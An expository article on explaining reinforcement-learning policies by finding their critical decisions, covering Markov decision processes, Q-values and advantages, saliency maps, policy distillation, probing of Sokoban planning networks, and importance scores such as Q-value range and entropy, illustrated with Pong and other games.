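# Explaining reinforcement-learning policies through their critical decisions

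## Policies, runs and values in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The program acts, its surroundings change, and a number called the reward measures how well it is doing. Training adjusts the program so that it more often takes actions that tend to lead to high reward. Researchers have used these methods to build programs that play Go and Atari games, to control robots, and more recently to train large language models.

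Training produces a policy, a rule that maps each situation to an action, usually in the form of a neural network. The policy comes without reasons for its actions. Because it acts at every time step, a few minutes of play can involve thousands of choices, too many for a person to review one by one. One line of research therefore looks only for the choices that determine the outcome. Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020) encouraged this approach by conjecturing in *Ranking Policy Decisions* that only a small share of a policy's decisions improve on a simple default action. The approach raises the questions of whether few decisions matter, whether they can be found, and whether seeing them helps a person understand the policy better.

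### Pong as a decision process

Pong is a video game version of table tennis. Two players slide paddles up and down opposite edges of the screen to hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores a point when the opponent misses. In the usual research set-up, a program, called the agent, controls one paddle, and everything else, including the opponent, is its environment.

The state is a complete description of the situation at one time step. In Pong, it consists of the positions of both paddles and the position, direction and speed of the ball. A single screen image leaves out some of this, such as the ball's direction, so networks are commonly given the last four images together. This input is strictly an observation, a possibly incomplete view of the state, but most papers call both "state".

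An action is a move the program can make at a given step. *Learning to Play Pong using Policy Gradient Learning* (2018) describes three: up, down and still. The Atari version nominally has six, but *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games* (2019) lists three of these as duplicates of the others. The reward is +1 when the program scores a point, −1 when the opponent does, and 0 at every other step. Play stops when one side has 21 points, according to the 2018 paper. Nearly every step therefore earns 0, and the reward alone doesn't show which of the preceding moves won or lost the point.

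One complete game, from the first serve to the twenty-first point, is a run. (Papers also use the words episode, trajectory, rollout and execution.) Written down, a run is a sequence of states and actions,

$$\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, s_2, \dots)$$

with a reward at each step. Atari games draw 60 images a second, and researchers often let the network choose a new action only at every fourth image and repeat it in between. That still makes 15 decisions a second, or 2,700 in a three-minute game.

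This arrangement is formally called a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a distribution over starting states $\rho_0$, and a transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$, which gives the probability of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. This helps when explaining a policy, because if the state already contains everything about the past that affects the future, we can ask how much the choice in that state matters without asking how the game got there.

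Write $\pi(a \mid s)$ for the probability that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. The probability of a whole run of $T$ steps is then

$$P(\tau \mid \pi) = \rho_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The policy determines only the $\pi$ factors, and the game determines the rest. A single lost point is therefore weak evidence of a bad decision, because the program may have moved well and been beaten by an unlucky bounce.

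### Return and discount

The total reward of a run is its return. A program that wins a game of Pong 21 to 15 has a return of 6. Many methods do not add the rewards up at face value, though. They multiply each one by a discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. Counted from step $t$, the return becomes

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

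The discount keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end, and it favours policies that reach their goal sooner. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and as 0.84 if it arrives after 17. With $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward would count, so training on Pong would give no credit for moves that are rewarded on a later step, which are almost all of them.

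Discounting also affects which decisions appear critical. At 15 decisions a second, a point scored 100 steps later is just under seven seconds away, and it counts for only 0.37 of its full value. Any measure of importance based on discounted returns shrinks the effect of an early decision by the same factor. A move that decides the point seven seconds later can then look less important than one that only improves the odds just before the ball arrives.

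### Values and advantages

Most of the time in Pong, the paddle's movements hardly matter. Spielberg and Azaria (2022), in *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning*, call the program's actions irrelevant while the ball is moving away from its paddle, and suggest a rough score of importance that is zero then and rises as the ball comes back. Ordinary people seem to share the intuition. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, showed participants six situations from the game, and the participants agreed that only two were critical. In the other four, the paddle had plenty of time to reach the ball.

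To turn the intuition into numbers one needs the notion of value, meaning the return to expect from some point onwards. The definitions are standard, and OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening of its introductory course on the subject, gives them in roughly this form. The state value $V$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the policy makes every choice from there on:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[G_t \mid s_t = s,\ \text{then follow } \pi\right].$$

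The Q-value is the expected return if the program takes some particular action $a$ in state $s$, perhaps one the policy would never have picked, and the policy makes every choice after that:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a,\ \text{then follow } \pi\right].$$

The state value is the average of the Q-values, weighted by how often the policy takes each action. The difference between the two is the advantage, which measures how much better or worse an action is than the policy's own average behaviour in that state:

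$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s).$$

Suppose the ball is close to the program's edge of the screen and heading for a spot just above the paddle. The policy moves up with probability 0.8 and otherwise picks one of the other two actions at random.

| Action | Probability under the policy | Q-value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.27 |
| Still | 0.1 | −0.4 | −0.83 |
| Down | 0.1 | −0.9 | −1.33 |

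The state value is $0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times (-0.4) + 0.1 \times (-0.9) = 0.43$. Subtracting it from each Q-value gives the advantages in the last column, which always add up to zero when weighted by the probabilities.

The probabilities and the Q-value for "still" are made up, but the other two Q-values are realistic. An early deep Q-network (a neural network that maps the screen to one Q-value for each action) gave all actions in Pong values of around 0.7 while the ball was still on its way. As the ball got near, the value for "up" stayed high and the value for "down" dropped to −0.9. In the earlier situation, every advantage is close to zero, so the policy might as well choose at random.

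The advantage of the action that the policy took doesn't work as a measure of importance, because it can shrink when the policy changes even if the stakes stay the same. If further training leaves the Q-values unchanged but makes the policy move up with probability 0.98 and divide the rest equally, the state value rises to about 0.67 and the advantage of "up" falls to about 0.03. A wrong move still loses the point, but the policy now almost always moves up, so the value of "up" is only slightly above the policy's average. For a policy that always moves up, the advantage of "up" is exactly zero. A usable measure has to look at the spread between the actions' Q-values, which in the table is 1.6 from best to worst both before and after the further training.

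A second limitation comes from the words "then follow $\pi$". A Q-value describes a single departure from the policy, after which the policy takes over again and corrects what it can. When the ball is 40 steps away, one step in the wrong direction barely lowers the expected return, because 39 steps remain to make up for it. The same is true of each of the next several steps. But a paddle that moves the wrong way for all 40 steps will probably miss. A group of decisions can therefore matter a great deal even when no single decision in it does, so "irrelevant" is a little too strong a word for what the paddle does while the ball flies away.

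Papers use the word Q-value for two different quantities. $Q^{\pi}$ assumes that the policy under study makes the later choices. The optimal Q-value, $Q^{*}$, assumes that the best possible policy makes them, and deep Q-networks estimate this one. The notation does not always show which is meant. Huang and colleagues write $Q^{\pi}$, but their formula takes the maximum over the next action, which is how one computes $Q^{*}$. The two are nearly equal for an excellent policy, but for a faulty one they can give completely different results about which moments are critical. If a policy never reaches high balls, for example, a single step up does not help when one comes, because the policy will go on to miss it anyway. All the values of $Q^{\pi}$ are then about equally bad, and the state looks unimportant. The values of $Q^{*}$ in the same state differ widely between actions, because a competent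 player could still save the point. Somebody checking a policy for faults would surely want to see that state.

### Deterministic and stochastic policies

A deterministic policy gives the same action every time it meets the same state. A stochastic policy gives each action a probability, and the program draws an action at random according to those probabilities. In a game like Pong, the network of a stochastic policy outputs one score per action, and a formula called the softmax converts the scores into probabilities. When actions are continuous quantities, such as the forces on a robot's joints, the network commonly outputs the mean of a bell curve, and the program draws the action from that curve. A stochastic policy becomes deterministic if the program always takes the most probable action.

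A policy's action probabilities may indicate which states are important. For example, a policy might choose evenly among up, down and still while the ball flies away, but almost always choose up when a high ball arrives. The difference would mark the second situation as critical. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this pattern, because a policy that always moves up while the ball is far away loses no points by doing so. Huang and colleagues warn that training for return alone can produce policies that are almost deterministic everywhere, which makes every state appear critical. They used a training method that also rewards the policy for acting randomly, so that it strongly favors one action only where doing so increases return.

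A single run also proves little because of randomness. The same policy can produce two different games from the same opening, and the environment may be random too. Claims about importance therefore refer to averages over many runs.

### What a method needs access to

Some methods for finding critical decisions work on any policy, and others work only on certain kinds of policy. Saulières (2026) calls the first model-agnostic and the second model-specific in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, a review of more than 250 papers. Model-agnostic methods treat the policy as a black box. An investigator can watch it act, and can query it by giving it a state and recording the action it returns, but cannot look inside. Model-specific methods use the policy's internals, such as the network's weights.

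The term "black box" covers more than one level of access. The method of Pouget and colleagues assumes nothing about how the policy represents its rule or how it learned it, but the investigator must be able to run the policy many times and overrule some of its actions. This is easy in a video game and much harder with a car on a public road. Huang and colleagues also describe their approach as suitable for black-box policies, but it needs either the policy's action probabilities or a table or network of Q-values, neither of which is available from a system that outputs only its final action.

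Q-values are often the hardest of these to obtain. Some training methods learn them alongside the policy or in place of one, while others never produce them. A Q-network's outputs are estimates and can be wrong, particularly in situations that were rare in training.

An investigator with a simulator can estimate $Q^{\pi}$ without the network. For each action available in a given state, the investigator sets the game to that state, forces the action, lets the policy play to the end and records the return. Repeating this many times and averaging the returns gives $Q^{\pi}$ directly, and more repetitions make the estimate more precise. For the 2,700 decisions of one three-minute game, with three actions and 100 repetitions each, this requires 810,000 continuations. If each lasts half a game on average, the policy must make more than a billion further decisions. Stopping every continuation at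 the next point would take far less computation but would miss any effect that a decision has beyond that point.

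## Why a policy that acts at every step is hard to interpret

The most obvious obstacle to interpreting a policy that acts at every step is the number of decisions it makes, which also makes the other obstacles worse. A three-minute game of Pong contains 2,700 decisions. Even with the Q-values for every step, an investigator who spent ten seconds on each decision would need seven and a half hours to read the game, and the next game may not resemble it.

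### Consequences that arrive late

In Pong, a bad move loses a point within seconds. In Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a small warehouse onto marked target squares, the consequences can take much longer to appear. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and the level is lost unless that corner is a target. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) studies a version in which every step carries a penalty of 0.1, so the fatal push is penalized no more than any other step. The program can then walk around until the run ends without any sign of which step made the level unwinnable.

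Good moves can be just as hard to explain. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that the network's internal activity predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead. The network may therefore push a box because of a route it will not take until much later. Someone who looks only at the current board and the next few moves will miss that reason.

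### States that the policy brought about

A policy's actions affect which states it meets later, whereas a program that labels photographs can get one wrong without affecting the next. For example, a Pong paddle might drift to the bottom of the screen while the ball is away, then only just reach a high ball. The paddle would not have needed that final dash if it had stayed near the middle, even though the dash looks skilful on its own. An explanation of the last action takes the state as given, so it leaves out the drift that made the dash necessary.

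A policy's actions affect which states it reaches, so an investigator who only watches runs doesn't learn how it would behave in states it steers away from. Those can include states only slightly different from the ones the investigator has seen.

### No readable rule

A policy network computes its action using a large set of numbers called parameters. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) uses a standard Atari network with 1.7 million of them. Reading them individually does not explain the policy, because two networks with different parameters can behave alike, so a single parameter has no fixed meaning.

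A high score doesn't show which rule a policy follows either. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained Pong agents that scored well and seemed to respond to sensible parts of the screen. When they made the opponent's paddle invisible but let it play as before, the agents failed even to catch the ball. The built-in opponent constantly follows the ball, so the height of its paddle indicates the height of the ball, and the agents had learned to rely on the paddle. In ordinary games, following the opponent and following the ball lead to much the same moves, so watching more of those games would not reliably show which rule an agent uses.

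### Choices that reward left open

An observer may look for a reason behind an action when there is none. If a character in a game is falling and can't steer, it makes no difference which direction the policy picks. If a target lies up and to the left, going up first may be exactly as good as going left first. Training provides no basis for choosing between such actions. Schaul and colleagues call the set of policies with the same value as a given policy its null space, and note that it can be large in commonly studied games.

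They also measured how often a network's preferred action changes during training. In a typical Atari set-up, a single update changed it in about 10% of states. (The median guess among more than 50 practitioners was that this would take 1,000 updates.) Late in training on Pong, when the score had stopped changing, each update still changed the preferred action in about 5% of states. The researchers attribute this mostly to noisy updates to a network in which every update can affect every state. Ties between actions are not the main cause, since most of the changes were not between actions known to be equivalent. But large null spaces help explain why the changes did so little harm. If someone asks why the finished policy moved up at a particular moment, the policy from one update earlier may have moved down there and scored just as well.

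Taufeeque and colleagues examined how their Sokoban network chose between two equally good routes for a box, down and then right or right and then down. Both routes appeared in the network's internal activity and suppressed each other until one dominated. The network chose to go down first because the connections that sustain "down" happened to be stronger than those that sustain "right", which an observer could not tell from the board.

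However, some moves that look idle serve a purpose. The Sokoban network in the 2024 analysis sometimes moves in circles at the start of a level. This gives it extra time to compute before it commits to a course of action, and training encourages the behavior. An observer who judged these moves by their effect on the boxes would call them pointless.

Policies that always act alike can still differ in how much each input influences them. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, trained 100 networks to imitate the same expert in a game where a taxi must deliver passengers before it runs out of fuel. For each network, they built a complete chart of the states it could reach and the probabilities of moving between them. According to these charts, 82 of the networks behaved identically and always completed the required five jobs.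 But the ranking of inputs by their influence on the output differed between networks. For example, fuel ranked second in some networks and third in others.

These differences mattered when the task changed. Gross and colleagues took five networks that behaved identically over five jobs and asked them to complete seven. Two never finished, one always did, and the other two succeeded with probabilities of 0.18 and 0.94. The experiment shows that identical behaviour on one task isn't enough to determine which explanation is right, and that the answer may matter on another task. Because the networks had learned by imitation instead of from rewards, the experiment doesn't show how common the effect is in reinforcement learning.

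### Explaining single actions with saliency maps

Researchers commonly divide explanations into local and global ones, as Saulières describes. A local explanation accounts for the choice of action in one state, and a global explanation describes the whole policy. Either kind can be convincing but wrong. An earlier survey, also called *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022), therefore lists fidelity among the measures of a good explanation. Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the model really does.

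A saliency map, a common form of local explanation, is an image of the screen with the influential regions highlighted. One method is to blur a small patch of the screen, feed the altered image to the network and record how much its scores for the actions change, then repeat this for each patch. Other methods hide whole objects, or use the network's derivatives to calculate its sensitivity to each pixel.

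Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, used such maps to revise their explanation of how an agent played Pong. The agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent couldn't return. From watching it play, they had supposed that it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. But the maps suggested that, as the ball approached, the network was sensitive to little besides its own paddle, and hardly at all to the ball. The researchers concluded that the agent was probably exploiting the game's determinism, meaning that the same moves always have the same results.

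The second explanation may be better than the first, but it is still an interpretation of a saliency map. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how often researchers check such interpretations. In 11 papers, they found 46 claims about agents that relied on saliency maps. Forty of these proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with further experimental evidence.

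Atrey and colleagues then tested these explanations by changing the game itself, using versions of two Atari games in which a researcher can move objects and alter the score. They did this instead of blurring patches because blurring creates an image that the game would never produce, so the network's response is hard to interpret. They turned each explanation into a prediction about what the saliency map should show after the change.

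In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Agents often open a tunnel through the wall, and a popular explanation is that they have learned to aim at it. Researchers tested this explanation using a saliency map, which highlighted the tunnel. If the network recognised tunnels, the highlight should have moved with the tunnel when the researchers shifted the wall sideways. Instead, it grew weaker when the wall moved left and stronger when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the pattern. The highlight depended on where the tunnel was on the screen, which is evidence against a general skill of aiming at tunnels.

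The other two stories concerned Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man:

| Observation from the maps | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The displayed score is often as salient as the player's own figure | They froze the number, randomised it, reset it at intervals or made it count down | Play worsened by differing amounts while the saliency of the score stayed much the same; the correlations between the two changes were 0.04 to 0.27 |
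| Enemies seem more salient when they are close | They moved enemies nearer to the player and further away | Almost no relation between distance and saliency; the correlations were −0.06 to 0.04 |

The highlight on the score reflected a real effect, since changing the score did affect play, but the strength of the highlight gave almost no indication of how much a change would hurt. For the enemies, the pattern that human viewers thought they saw wasn't there. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for generating hypotheses but can't explain behaviour by themselves. Three case studies in two games can't show how often such explanations fail, but they do show that a plausible explanation needs testing.

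*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a similar measurement in this exploratory way. It followed ten agents in each of several versions of Pong throughout their training. The networks responded mainly to the displayed scores at first, then to the ball, then to the opponent's paddle, and only late to their own paddle. That last shift coincided with better play, which is a useful clue about what the agents were learning but doesn't by itself prove that the shift caused the improvement.

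Even a perfectly faithful saliency map would not show which decisions are critical, because it measures how much the screen affects the action, not how much the action affects the result. While the ball is flying away in Pong, moving up and moving down are equally good, so a tiny change in the image may switch the network's choice. The map then shows a strong effect even though the choice doesn't matter. There is also one map for every decision, so a person has as much to review as before. Some researchers have added saliency maps to short clips of an agent's play, but they needed another method to choose the clips.

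### Copying a policy into simpler rules

Global explanations describe the whole policy at once instead of producing many separate maps. A common approach is distillation, which trains a simple model to copy the actions of the complicated one. Saulières counts 34 works that do this, half of them with decision trees. A decision tree consists of branching questions about the state, such as whether the ball is above the paddle. Each path through the questions ends in an action, so a reader can trace how the tree reached its choice.

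The copy has to be accurate where accuracy matters. VIPER, a method from 2018 that Milani and colleagues describe, therefore trains its trees mostly on states with a high value of

$$V^{\pi}(s) - \min_{a} Q^{\pi}(s,a),$$

which is the gap between the policy's expected return and the return after the worst available action. In the earlier Pong example, the gap is $0.43 - (-0.9) = 1.33$. Where the gap is close to zero, a tree can choose the wrong action at little cost.

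Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2025), in *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies*, replace the tree with a patchwork of simple formulas. Their method divides the set of states into regions and fits one linear formula to the policy's actions in each. Every region has an anchor point, and a state belongs to the region whose anchor is nearest. (Mathematicians call this a Voronoi partition.)

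The method starts with one region and improves the division as it collects runs of the original policy. At regular intervals, it follows a run and compares the formulas' actions with the policy's. When the average error in a region grows too large, the current state becomes the anchor of a new region, provided it is far enough from the old anchor. At longer intervals, the method merges neighbouring regions with nearly equal formulas. In the final stage, it only refines the formulas.

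One of their test tasks is a square room with sides of length 1, a goal in the corner near $(0,0)$ and a pit in the middle. The agent sees its coordinates $x$ and $y$ and chooses how far to move in each direction. The best copy of the policy had 13 regions. In the region anchored at $(0.545, 0.817)$, beyond the pit as seen from the goal, the rule is

$$a_x = -0.124x - 0.035y - 0.964, \qquad a_y = 0.082x - 1.027y + 0.226.$$

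Each action value must lie between −1 and 1, and the agent moves by a tenth of that value. At the anchor, the formulas give about −1.06 for $x$, which is capped at −1, and −0.57 for $y$. The agent reduces $x$ at full speed and $y$ at a little over half speed, which takes it past the pit on the way to the goal. A reader can check this by hand, which nobody could do with the original network.

Distillation lowered the average return from 16.6 to 12.7 over many repetitions, though the median fell only from 17.0 to 15.4. Most of the loss came from a minority of runs, more than one in eight, whose average return was −8.0. Deproost and colleagues saw that the copies sometimes failed to avoid the pit, and they suggest using more regions or more complex formulas around it. The method's error measure may be part of the problem, since it counts a deviation in open space as heavily as an equal one at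 the edge of the pit. A copy can therefore be close to the original on average and still fail in the few places where a mistake sharply lowers the return.

On their other task, in which a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, the best copy used 32 regions. The average return was 93.5 both before and after distillation, so simple rules need not perform worse. But both tasks have only two input numbers, whereas a Pong network that takes four 84-by-84-pixel images as input has more than 28,000. Deproost and colleagues also concede that the borders of their regions are hard to interpret, because each border depends on the positions of the surrounding anchors.

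Distillation has a limit that a better fit doesn't remove. Milani and colleagues point out that the readable model explains its own decisions and only approximates the policy that people wanted to understand. It has also learned only from states that the original policy visited, so if a small error takes it into unfamiliar states, it may not respond as the original would.

### When a simple policy is also the best one

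In some tasks there is no need to copy a complicated policy, because a simple one is already optimal. Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022), in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, proved this for mazes with rectangular obstacles. For a maze with $k$ obstacles in $d$ dimensions, there is always a decision tree that reaches the goal by a shortest route and has a depth of at most

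$$O(\log k + 2^d).$$

The depth is the largest number of tests on any path from the tree's root to an action. On a flat floor, $d = 2$, so the depth grows only logarithmically with the number of obstacles.

The proof extends the edges of all the obstacles into straight lines across the floor. These lines divide the floor into rectangles, each either entirely free or entirely blocked. From any free position, at least one shortest route to the goal goes to a corner of the agent's rectangle and then from corner to corner. The tree finds the agent's rectangle by repeatedly halving the set of candidates, then compares the total distance to the goal through each of its four corners.

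The construction works because mazes usually have several equally short routes, so Mansour and colleagues can pick one that is easy to describe. A trained network's choices among such routes are arbitrary rather than designed to be readable.

The result is narrower than the paper's title might suggest. The proof assumes a known maze in which moves work as intended, or fail with the same fixed probability everywhere. It produces a new policy rather than explaining an existing one. The tree can also be far too large to read as a whole, even though it is shallow and each decision is easy to follow. With 100 obstacles, about 16 questions are enough to find the right rectangle, but there can be some 40,000 rectangles. The paper leaves open whether good readable policies exist for Go, chess and Atari games.

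### Looking inside the network

A more direct approach is to study the computation in the original network. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) investigated whether a network that plays Sokoban plans ahead, although nobody had built a planning procedure into it. They guessed that a plan would specify whether the agent will later push a box off each square and in which direction. They then trained probes, which are small statistical models, to predict these facts from the network's internal activity.

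The probes predicted the later pushes far better than similar models that saw only the board. The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew from both ends at once, and the network replaced some of them when they turned out to be blocked.

A probe can pick up information that the network holds but never uses, so Bush and colleagues also tested whether the plans controlled behaviour. They designed 50 levels with a short route and a long one, and expanded these to 400 by rotating and reflecting them. The agent normally took the short route. They then altered the network's activity to erase the short route from the plan and write in the start of the long one. Depending on the layer they altered, the agent solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of cases when they changed the plan for its own path, and in 56% to 81% when they changed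 the plan for a box's path. Random changes of similar size succeeded in at most 34% of cases.

This is much stronger evidence than a saliency map provides, because the researchers predicted a specific change in behaviour and then produced it, but it took a great deal of work. Taufeeque and colleagues went further with a closely related network and inspected all 96 of its channels by hand. Each channel is a grid of internal values laid out like the board. They could find no clear meaning for 21 of them. Erasing the stored contents of the 59 channels that seemed to hold routes cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37, so their labels capture much of what matters, but not everything. Both research teams also benefited from a network whose internal layout matches the game board square by square, which is not true of many other policies.

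A plan that someone can read in full still doesn't show which steps are critical. It may contain dozens of moves, and one wrong push might ruin the level while a wrong step elsewhere causes only a short delay. Saliency maps and distilled rules explain the action in any state, but they also don't indicate which of the thousands of decisions deserve attention. VIPER's formula comes closest to doing this, because it scores states by how much reward the worst action would lose, but the method uses those scores only to train the tree and doesn't show them to the reader.

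## Scoring a decision from the agent's own values and action probabilities

VIPER's formula belongs to a family of scores that researchers have used since the 1990s. The most common member, the Q-value range, is the gap between the best and the worst Q-value in a state:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a).$$

If a policy always takes the action with the highest Q-value, its state value equals that Q-value, so VIPER's score and the range are the same number.

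Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, trace the range to Clouse's doctoral thesis, *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning* (1996). Clouse studied a learner that could ask a teacher for help, and used the range to estimate its confidence. A small range meant that the learner's Q-values were nearly the same for every action, which was a reason to ask for help.

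Torrey and Taylor used the same formula for nearly the opposite purpose, which was to decide when a trained teacher should advise a student program. The teacher watched the student play and could tell it the right action only a fixed number of times, so it saved its advice for states where the range of its own Q-values was large. A small range suggests that the choice doesn't matter when the Q-values come from an expert, but when they come from a beginner, it may only mean that the beginner has not yet learned the difference.

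In the Pac-Man experiments, the teacher could give advice 1,000 times, about half the number of moves in one well-played game. When teacher and student used the same learning method and the same description of the game, students learned somewhat faster if the teacher gave advice in high-range states than if it gave all its advice at the start. In some other pairings there was no significant difference. The results for each pair come from the best of ten thresholds, so they slightly overstate the method's benefit. Students generally did better still when they announced their moves in advance and the teacher corrected only mistakes. The range measures how much the choice of action matters in a state, but it doesn't indicate whether a particular player is about to make a mistake there.

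Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, later used the range to choose clips of Pac-Man agents for people to watch.

### Best minus mean, variance and entropy

Huang and colleagues compared the best action with the average one instead of the worst. They call a state critical if

$$\max_a Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_a Q(s,a) > t,$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions and $t$ is a threshold. The left side is the expected loss from choosing one action at random instead of taking the best one. In the earlier Pong table, the average Q-value is −0.2, so the score is $0.7 - (-0.2) = 0.9$, compared with a range of 1.6. When actions are continuous, the investigator has to divide them into steps first. For a simulated car, Huang and colleagues used 200 steering commands.

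Variance is another way to measure the spread. In *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return*, Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2020) define a state's importance as how much knowing the action reduces the variance of the return. On average, this reduction equals the variance of the Q-values across the actions. They set the threshold so that 10% of states count as critical. Because they chose this percentage, it isn't evidence that critical states are rare.

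Scores based on Q-values are no use when only the action probabilities are available. For that case, Huang and colleagues propose the entropy of the probabilities, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices:

$$\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\ln \pi(a \mid s).$$

The entropy is zero if the policy always takes the same action. With four equally likely actions, it is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms). A state counts as critical if its entropy is below a threshold.

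Low entropy is only informative if the policy had a reason to act randomly elsewhere, which is why Huang and colleagues rewarded randomness in training. Their method adds a bonus for entropy to the training objective:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\left(r_t + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\right)\right].$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus for choosing actions at random. Random choice loses almost no return when the actions are about equally good, but it loses more than the bonus adds when one action is far better than the rest.

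They still found Q-values more reliable, because a policy can earn the bonus without behaving any more randomly. Their example is action clipping, in which the environment replaces any command beyond a limit with the limit itself. Suppose steering commands must lie between −1 and 1, and the car has to turn as hard as possible to the right. A policy can spread its commands over many values above 1, and the environment turns them all into 1. The entropy is high, so the state looks unimportant, even though the car makes the same sharp turn every time.

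By contrast, *CARL* (2025), a training method for language-model agents, treats high entropy over actions as the sign of a critical state. An investigator therefore has to check what entropy indicates for each kind of policy before using it as a score.

### Two states that the scores rank differently

We can compare two states with four actions each. In the first, which we call the trap, three actions are equally good and one is disastrous, with Q-values of 10, 10, 10 and 0. In the second, the narrow path, one action is good and three are mediocre, with Q-values of 10, 4, 4 and 4. To calculate the entropy, we assume that the policy takes each action with probability proportional to $\exp(Q)$.

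| Score | Trap | Narrow path | More important state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst | 10 | 6 | Trap |
| Variance | 18.75 | 6.75 | Trap |
| Best minus mean | 2.5 | 4.5 | Narrow path |
| Entropy (low means important) | 1.10 nats | 0.05 nats | Narrow path |

Which ranking is better depends on the kind of mistake being considered. The worst possible malfunction is in the trap, where a single action can lose 10. A random slip is worse on the narrow path, where three of the four actions lose 6, than in the trap, where only one action loses anything.

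The narrow path is also more useful for explaining a policy, because it shows the viewer the only good move. In the trap, the viewer sees one of three equally good moves and learns nothing about the fourth, which is why the state scored so highly.

The entropy ranking also depends on how much weight training gave to randomness. An entropy bonus with weight $\alpha$ favours a policy proportional to $\exp(Q/\alpha)$, and probabilities proportional to $\exp(Q)$ are the case $\alpha = 1$. With the same Q-values and $\alpha = 10$, the entropies become 1.32 nats for the trap and 1.35 for the narrow path, so the trap now ranks as slightly more important even though the consequences of the actions haven't changed.

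### Extra actions and disasters that nobody would choose

Adding an action to a state can raise the Q-value range but never lower it. Pac-Man has more moves available at a junction than in a corridor, and this favors junctions in the ranking regardless of what the moves lead to. Amir and Amir acknowledge this sensitivity and also warn that the range may make little sense when there are many actions, because the worst action may be one the agent would never consider.

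Spielberg and Azaria describe such a case, in which a car is driving along a straight, empty road. This hardly seems critical, but a sudden turn of the wheel would send the car into a wall, so the range is large along the whole road. The variance may be small, because most other actions, such as a slight change of speed, make little difference. Spielberg and Azaria suggest weighting each action by the probability that the agent takes it, which might come closer to human judgement.

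Weighting the variance almost removes the swerve from the calculation, but it has the same flaw as using the advantage of the action taken. In the Pong example, the further training lowers the weighted variance from 0.30 to 0.04, although the decision matters just as much as before.

The best-minus-mean score has its own problem, which is that adding duplicate actions can change it. With one good action worth 10 and one bad action worth 0, the score is 5. If a designer adds two buttons that do the same as the good action, the score falls to 2.5. If they do the same as the bad action instead, it rises to 7.5. The range is 10 in all three cases. For the simulated car, the score would depend on how many of the 200 steering commands were extreme.

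Errors in the Q-values add to the problem. Suppose all actions in a state are equally good, but a network's estimates of their values have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The true range is zero, but the expected range of the estimates is about 2.1 with four actions and 3.6 with 18, the full set of Atari joystick moves. The range also depends directly on the value of the worst action, and a policy that rarely takes bad actions gives its network little data to correct its estimates of them.

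Such errors matter most for agents with little training. Amir and Amir found that viewers clearly preferred range-based clips to random ones only for the best of their Pac-Man agents, and they suggest these errors as one possible reason.

### Dangers that the agent never learned

If a driving policy has never learned to stop at red lights, its estimated Q-values for braking and driving on are about the same there, so the range, the variance and the best-minus-mean score are all small. A policy trained with an entropy bonus would also give the two actions similar probabilities, so its entropy would be high. None of these scores would identify the red light as a critical state, even though the policy is dangerous there.

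Huang and colleagues call this a false negative and rely on people to spot it. A user who sees no red lights in a list of critical states should become suspicious and take control when a red light appears. But a missing state is harder to notice than a wrong action. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that because the list contains only examples, the user must work out which other states the policy would treat as critical. In their Pong trial, a list with a missing state did not significantly lower people's stated trust.

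The scores show which situations are important by the policy's own estimates, which helps in judging whether the policy has learned the task. If a self-driving car's list of critical situations includes empty pedestrian crossings but no red lights, that would be a good reason not to ride in it. The list may also omit some moments at which the car could crash.

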